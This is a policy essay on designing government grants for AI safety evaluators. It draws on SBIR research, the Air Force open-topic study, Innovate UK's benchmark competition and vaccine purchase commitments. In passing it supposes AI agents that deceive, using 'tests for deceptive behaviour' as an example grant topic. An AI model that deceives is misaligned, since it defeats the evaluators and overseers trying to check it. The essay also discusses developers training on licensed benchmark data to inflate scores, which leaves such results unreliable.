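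Lerner (1999), in *The Government as Venture Capitalist*, followed award winners and similar firms for about a decade. The winners grew faster and were more likely to attract venture capital, which is money invested in young firms in return for a share of the business. These gains appeared only in regions where venture capitalists were already active. Winning several awards did not improve a firm's performance further.

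One explanation is that the award works as a certificate. Lerner argues in *Public Venture Capital* that investors find young technology firms hard to judge, so they may take a government award as a sign that a firm is good. A fifth award would add little to what they learned from the first. He also warns that winners may have been better firms from the start. Officials like to claim credit for success, so they have a reason to pick firms that would have succeeded without the money. An official who wanted a grant scheme for AI evaluators to look good could do the same by funding METR, which already has plenty of donors.

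### Why agencies keep choosing the same firms

Repeat winners know the forms and the agency's needs, so they require less help from officials. Schönander argues that the Defense Department has rewarded officials for following procedure, which makes risky awards more dangerous to their careers than dull ones. A small government team awarding AI evaluation grants would probably also be inclined to favor bidders who cause no trouble.

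How an agency words its calls also seems to matter. In a conventional topic, the agency describes the problem it wants solved, while in an open topic, firms propose both the need and the solution. The table uses GAO's figures for eight of the 11 agencies.

| Agency | Awards from conventional topics, 2019–21 | Limits on applicants, 2024 | Phase II awards going to the 22 repeat winners, 2011–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
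| Homeland Security | 100% | None | 26% |
| Transportation | 100% | None | 23% |
| Defense | 69% | None | 17% |
| Energy | 92% | 10 proposals per Phase I call | 12% |
| NASA | 100% | 10 proposals per call, and a limit on awards | 10% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 100% | One proposal per call | 6% |
| Health and Human Services | 29% | None | 2% |
| National Science Foundation | 0% | One Phase I proposal per call | 0% |

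Agencies that specify what they want tend to give more to repeat winners, except where they limit applications. This correlation may not be causal, because an agency that needs missile parts, for example, will both write narrow calls and find few firms able to answer them. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) found that open calls attracted more first-time applicants. It also found that at three agencies more than a third of the calls labelled conventional were as broad as other agencies' open ones, so the labels are unreliable.

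Congress has tried to push repeat winners out by setting performance standards, such as a minimum ratio of Phase II to Phase I awards. Experienced firms that miss the stricter version can win no more than 20 new awards a year from each agency. Six firms missed it in 2023, and the penalty will affect few firms because most of those at risk win fewer than 20 anyway. A law signed in April 2026 requires every agency, starting in fiscal year 2027, to limit how many proposals a firm can submit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Each agency sets its own limit, so an agency could set one too high to change anything.

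The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Strengthening the Economic Promise of SBIR and STTR* recommends outreach, application help and simpler forms. These measures would shift some awards to new firms without banning anyone, whereas capping awards to established firms does not bring in new ones.

### The Air Force experiment with open topics

The best evidence on the effects of specification comes from the US Air Force, which in 2018 began running open competitions alongside its conventional ones. Under one conventional topic, the Air Force sought an affordable, durable, electrically conductive replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In the open competitions, firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

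In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared firms that narrowly won funding with firms that narrowly missed it, across many competitions and adjusting for their rank. Comparing all winners with all losers would mislead, because better firms are more likely to win. But if 20 firms apply and the budget covers five, the firms ranked fifth and sixth are probably about equally good, though only the fifth gets the money. Three officials scored each proposal separately and the budget set the cutoff, so no single official could easily push a favourite over it.

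The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. By early 2023, winning an open award had raised a firm's chance of getting an ordinary defence contract by 11.4 percentage points, compared with a sample average of about 17%. It had also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by about 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points.

Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although it was worth about $150,000, compared with about $50,000 for an open award. Conventional awards did seem to make firms more likely to win further SBIR awards, while open awards did not. That finding bears most directly on grant-seeking, but it is also the least certain because it was only weakly significant.

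### Why specification may matter

Open competitions attracted firms that were somewhat younger and more often based near venture capitalists, so the results might reflect who applied rather than how the Air Force worded the call. Howell and colleagues found that adjusting for firms' age, size and technology made little difference. They also found that, among 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition and later to an open one, winning the open award raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points.

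They also used the text of proposals to measure how specific each conventional topic was, counting a topic as more specific if its proposals were more alike. Winning an award on a less specific topic led to more and better patents, while winning on a highly specific one reduced patenting, perhaps because the firm spent its time on something that only the Air Force wanted.

Howell and colleagues think open topics work because firms know about useful technologies that the military has never considered. A firm that wins can show investors that a very large customer is interested, which encourages both the firm and its investors to spend more on the technology.

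The findings call for caution, as the estimates are imprecise and the open programme was only a few years old. Nearly all its applicants in 2020 were new to the programme, compared with about 60% of conventional applicants a year earlier, but a young programme has had little time to produce repeat winners. There are also possible conflicts of interest, since Rathje worked for the Air Force, whose reform the study found successful, and Howell was an unpaid adviser to the Defense Department for the research. Patents and venture capital may also understate the value of conventional awards, since a good replacement for silver paint could be what the Air Force needed but of no interest to investors.

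### What this implies for a required standard

A government can word a grant for AI evaluators to leave the method to the applicant, as in "Find a better way to detect deception by AI agents", or to specify the work, as in "Carry out 50 audits against ISO/IEC 42001", which is like the silver paint example. The Air Force evidence suggests that the second wording would produce fewer new methods and might favour firms that had answered similar calls before. It could still be the right choice if the government wanted 50 audits and knew that the standard was good.

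Open grants seem likely to help AI evaluation, because evaluators often learn about new faults before officials do. But part of the Air Force's success came from the prospect of big military contracts after the first small award. Nobody has promised to buy tests for deceptive behaviour on that scale, so an open grant might pay for a clever method that is then abandoned.

The outcomes that Howell and colleagues measured, such as patents and venture capital, would also be poor measures of an evaluator's success. An evaluator that gives its tests away has no patents, and one that refuses outside investors to protect its independence has no venture capital. Bad work is also harder to detect in an evaluator than in the Air Force firms, which made products whose faults show in use, as when bad paint peels. An evaluator that writes excellent proposals but tests badly will find few faults, which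 is also what a good evaluator would find in a safe product.

Subsidised certification would be a closer comparison. Several governments, including India's, have refunded part of what small firms pay for ISO certificates. Good evidence on whether these firms then changed how they worked is hard to find. The number of certificates shows only how many firms passed an audit. Some may have passed by relabelling what they already did, as some Chinese firms did with their research spending.

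A government could cheaply gauge what a certificate is worth to firms by refunding the first one and counting how many firms renew at their own expense. Suppose 1,000 firms take the refund and 250 renew. The other 750 probably didn't think the certificate was worth its price, although some may have kept the new practices and dropped only the audit. To find out, the government would have to visit a random sample of the 750 and compare their practices with those of similar firms that never applied.

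### Britain's benchmark competition

One AI example is *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*, a competition that Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, opened in April 2026. It offers at least £4.5 million for projects costing between £500,000 and £750,000 each. Small firms can claim up to 70% of their costs and large ones up to half. The competition has a published call and timetable, whereas the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund appears not to have opened.

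Projects must concern health and life sciences or advanced materials, so most of the resulting tests will measure how useful AI is in those fields rather than whether it is dangerous. Each winner must also deliver a benchmark that outsiders can use, with a defined task, an open dataset, documentation and a complete "evaluation harness", the software that runs the test and scores the answers. But the call does not name a standard or a piece of software, so applicants can still choose their own methods.

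Innovate UK tells applicants to expect about a 10% chance of success, the rate used in the example above. Assessors score ten written answers of up to 4,400 words in total. One answer, twice the usual length, covers the technical work and how the applicant will validate it. The rest cover matters such as the team, costs, risks, intellectual property and the market. This gives a firm that is good at business cases an advantage over one that is only good at building tests, as the fourth premise predicts. However, the agency rejects proposals that lack a named baseline and numerical targets, and a business can lead only one application, so no firm can win by submitting many.

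The call's rules follow from its aim to "fuel AI industry growth". Only a British business or research and technology organisation can lead a project, though universities and charities can join as partners. The project must also produce intellectual property that the winner can defend commercially. To do this, the winner publishes a sample of its data as the benchmark and keeps the rest to license to industry, partly for training AI models.

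That arrangement could weaken the test. A developer that bought the full dataset would be training its model on data very similar to the public benchmark, and would probably score better for that reason, as with Chatbot Arena's data. A winner could avoid this by taking the test data from a different source, but its product would then be less attractive to license.

No record of later use of the benchmark can exist yet, because projects may run until the end of August 2027. The grant covers a share of costs, so payment does not depend on later use. The agency could still ask winners to report, a year after finishing, which outside groups had used the benchmark.

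The UK's AI Security Institute has given grants for safety research and offered bounties for new tests of dangerous abilities. A bounty goes to whoever delivers a test that fits the description, so it involves less proposal-writing than a grant, but it still steers people towards the risks in the description. If the institute also asks for tests written in Inspect, its free testing software, it prescribes the tool but not the idea behind the test. There appears to be no public count of how often other groups have run the tests it paid for.

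Funders can make polished proposals less valuable by choosing winners partly by chance. In 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council drew winners at random from proposals that experts had judged good enough. Schönander reports that these projects did about as well as those chosen by ordinary peer review, and that the selection was less biased towards established researchers. Under this system, a newcomer to AI evaluation would need to write a sound proposal rather than the best one.

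### The case for a common format

People who favour prescription can reply that tests are much more useful when they share a format. If two evaluators use different software, prompts and scoring, nobody can tell whether a gap between their results comes from the models or the method. With a common harness, a third group can rerun the test and find out. A common harness also makes it easier to catch a careless evaluator and cheaper for a small one to start work.

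Comparability is a good reason to prescribe how evaluators package and document a test, but a weaker reason to prescribe what they test or what counts as a pass, because comparable results are of little use if the test misses the main danger. Even a required format can entrench short tests at the expense of long ones. A government could require the format only where it fits and ask applicants to justify exceptions, although officials who are short of time may prefer applicants who don't request any.

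### Paying for results

Another response to grant-seeking is to pay for finished work. The best-known model is the advance purchase commitment for vaccines. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation backed a $1.5 billion commitment for pneumococcal vaccines. Manufacturers received a subsidy only for the doses they supplied.

The commitment required a vaccine to meet a standard fixed in advance. Developing countries also had to want the doses, which gave a second check. Doses are easy to count, and clinical trials can show whether a vaccine prevents disease.

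Results are much harder to define for safety tests. If a government paid £5,000 for every fault found, an evaluator that listed 40 trivial faults would earn £200,000. One that spent six months establishing that a model had no serious faults would earn nothing, although its finding might be more useful. Paying more for serious faults would help, but someone would have to judge each fault's severity, and the developer and evaluator would argue about it.

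Paying evaluators only for finding faults that the government had planted in a model would reward skill directly. But evaluators would also learn to look for the kinds of faults officials know how to plant, and the most dangerous faults in a new model may be of a kind nobody has seen before.

Paying for use would be closer to the vaccine scheme. The 2026 American law moves SBIR in this direction by offering new awards of up to $30 million to firms that raise an equal amount from new private investors or from federal money outside the programme. This is a sensible test of whether a technology has customers, but an AI evaluator's most likely private customers are the developers whose models it tests. A rule that rewarded evaluators for finding private money could therefore end their grant-seeking but make them dependent on developers. Developers might also adopt the tests that make their models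 look good.

When measuring how much a test is used, a government could count only groups with no stake in the score, such as regulators, insurers and academics. It might pay an evaluator £300,000 for delivering a working test, and another £100,000 a year later if three such groups have run it and obtained consistent results. METR could manage the delay, but a new evaluator with little money would find it harder, so the first payment would need to cover most of the cost. The second payment would give evaluators some reason to care what happens to their tests after the grant ends. It would also give them a reason to build tests that are cheap and easy to run, although some of the most important tests are expensive and difficult.
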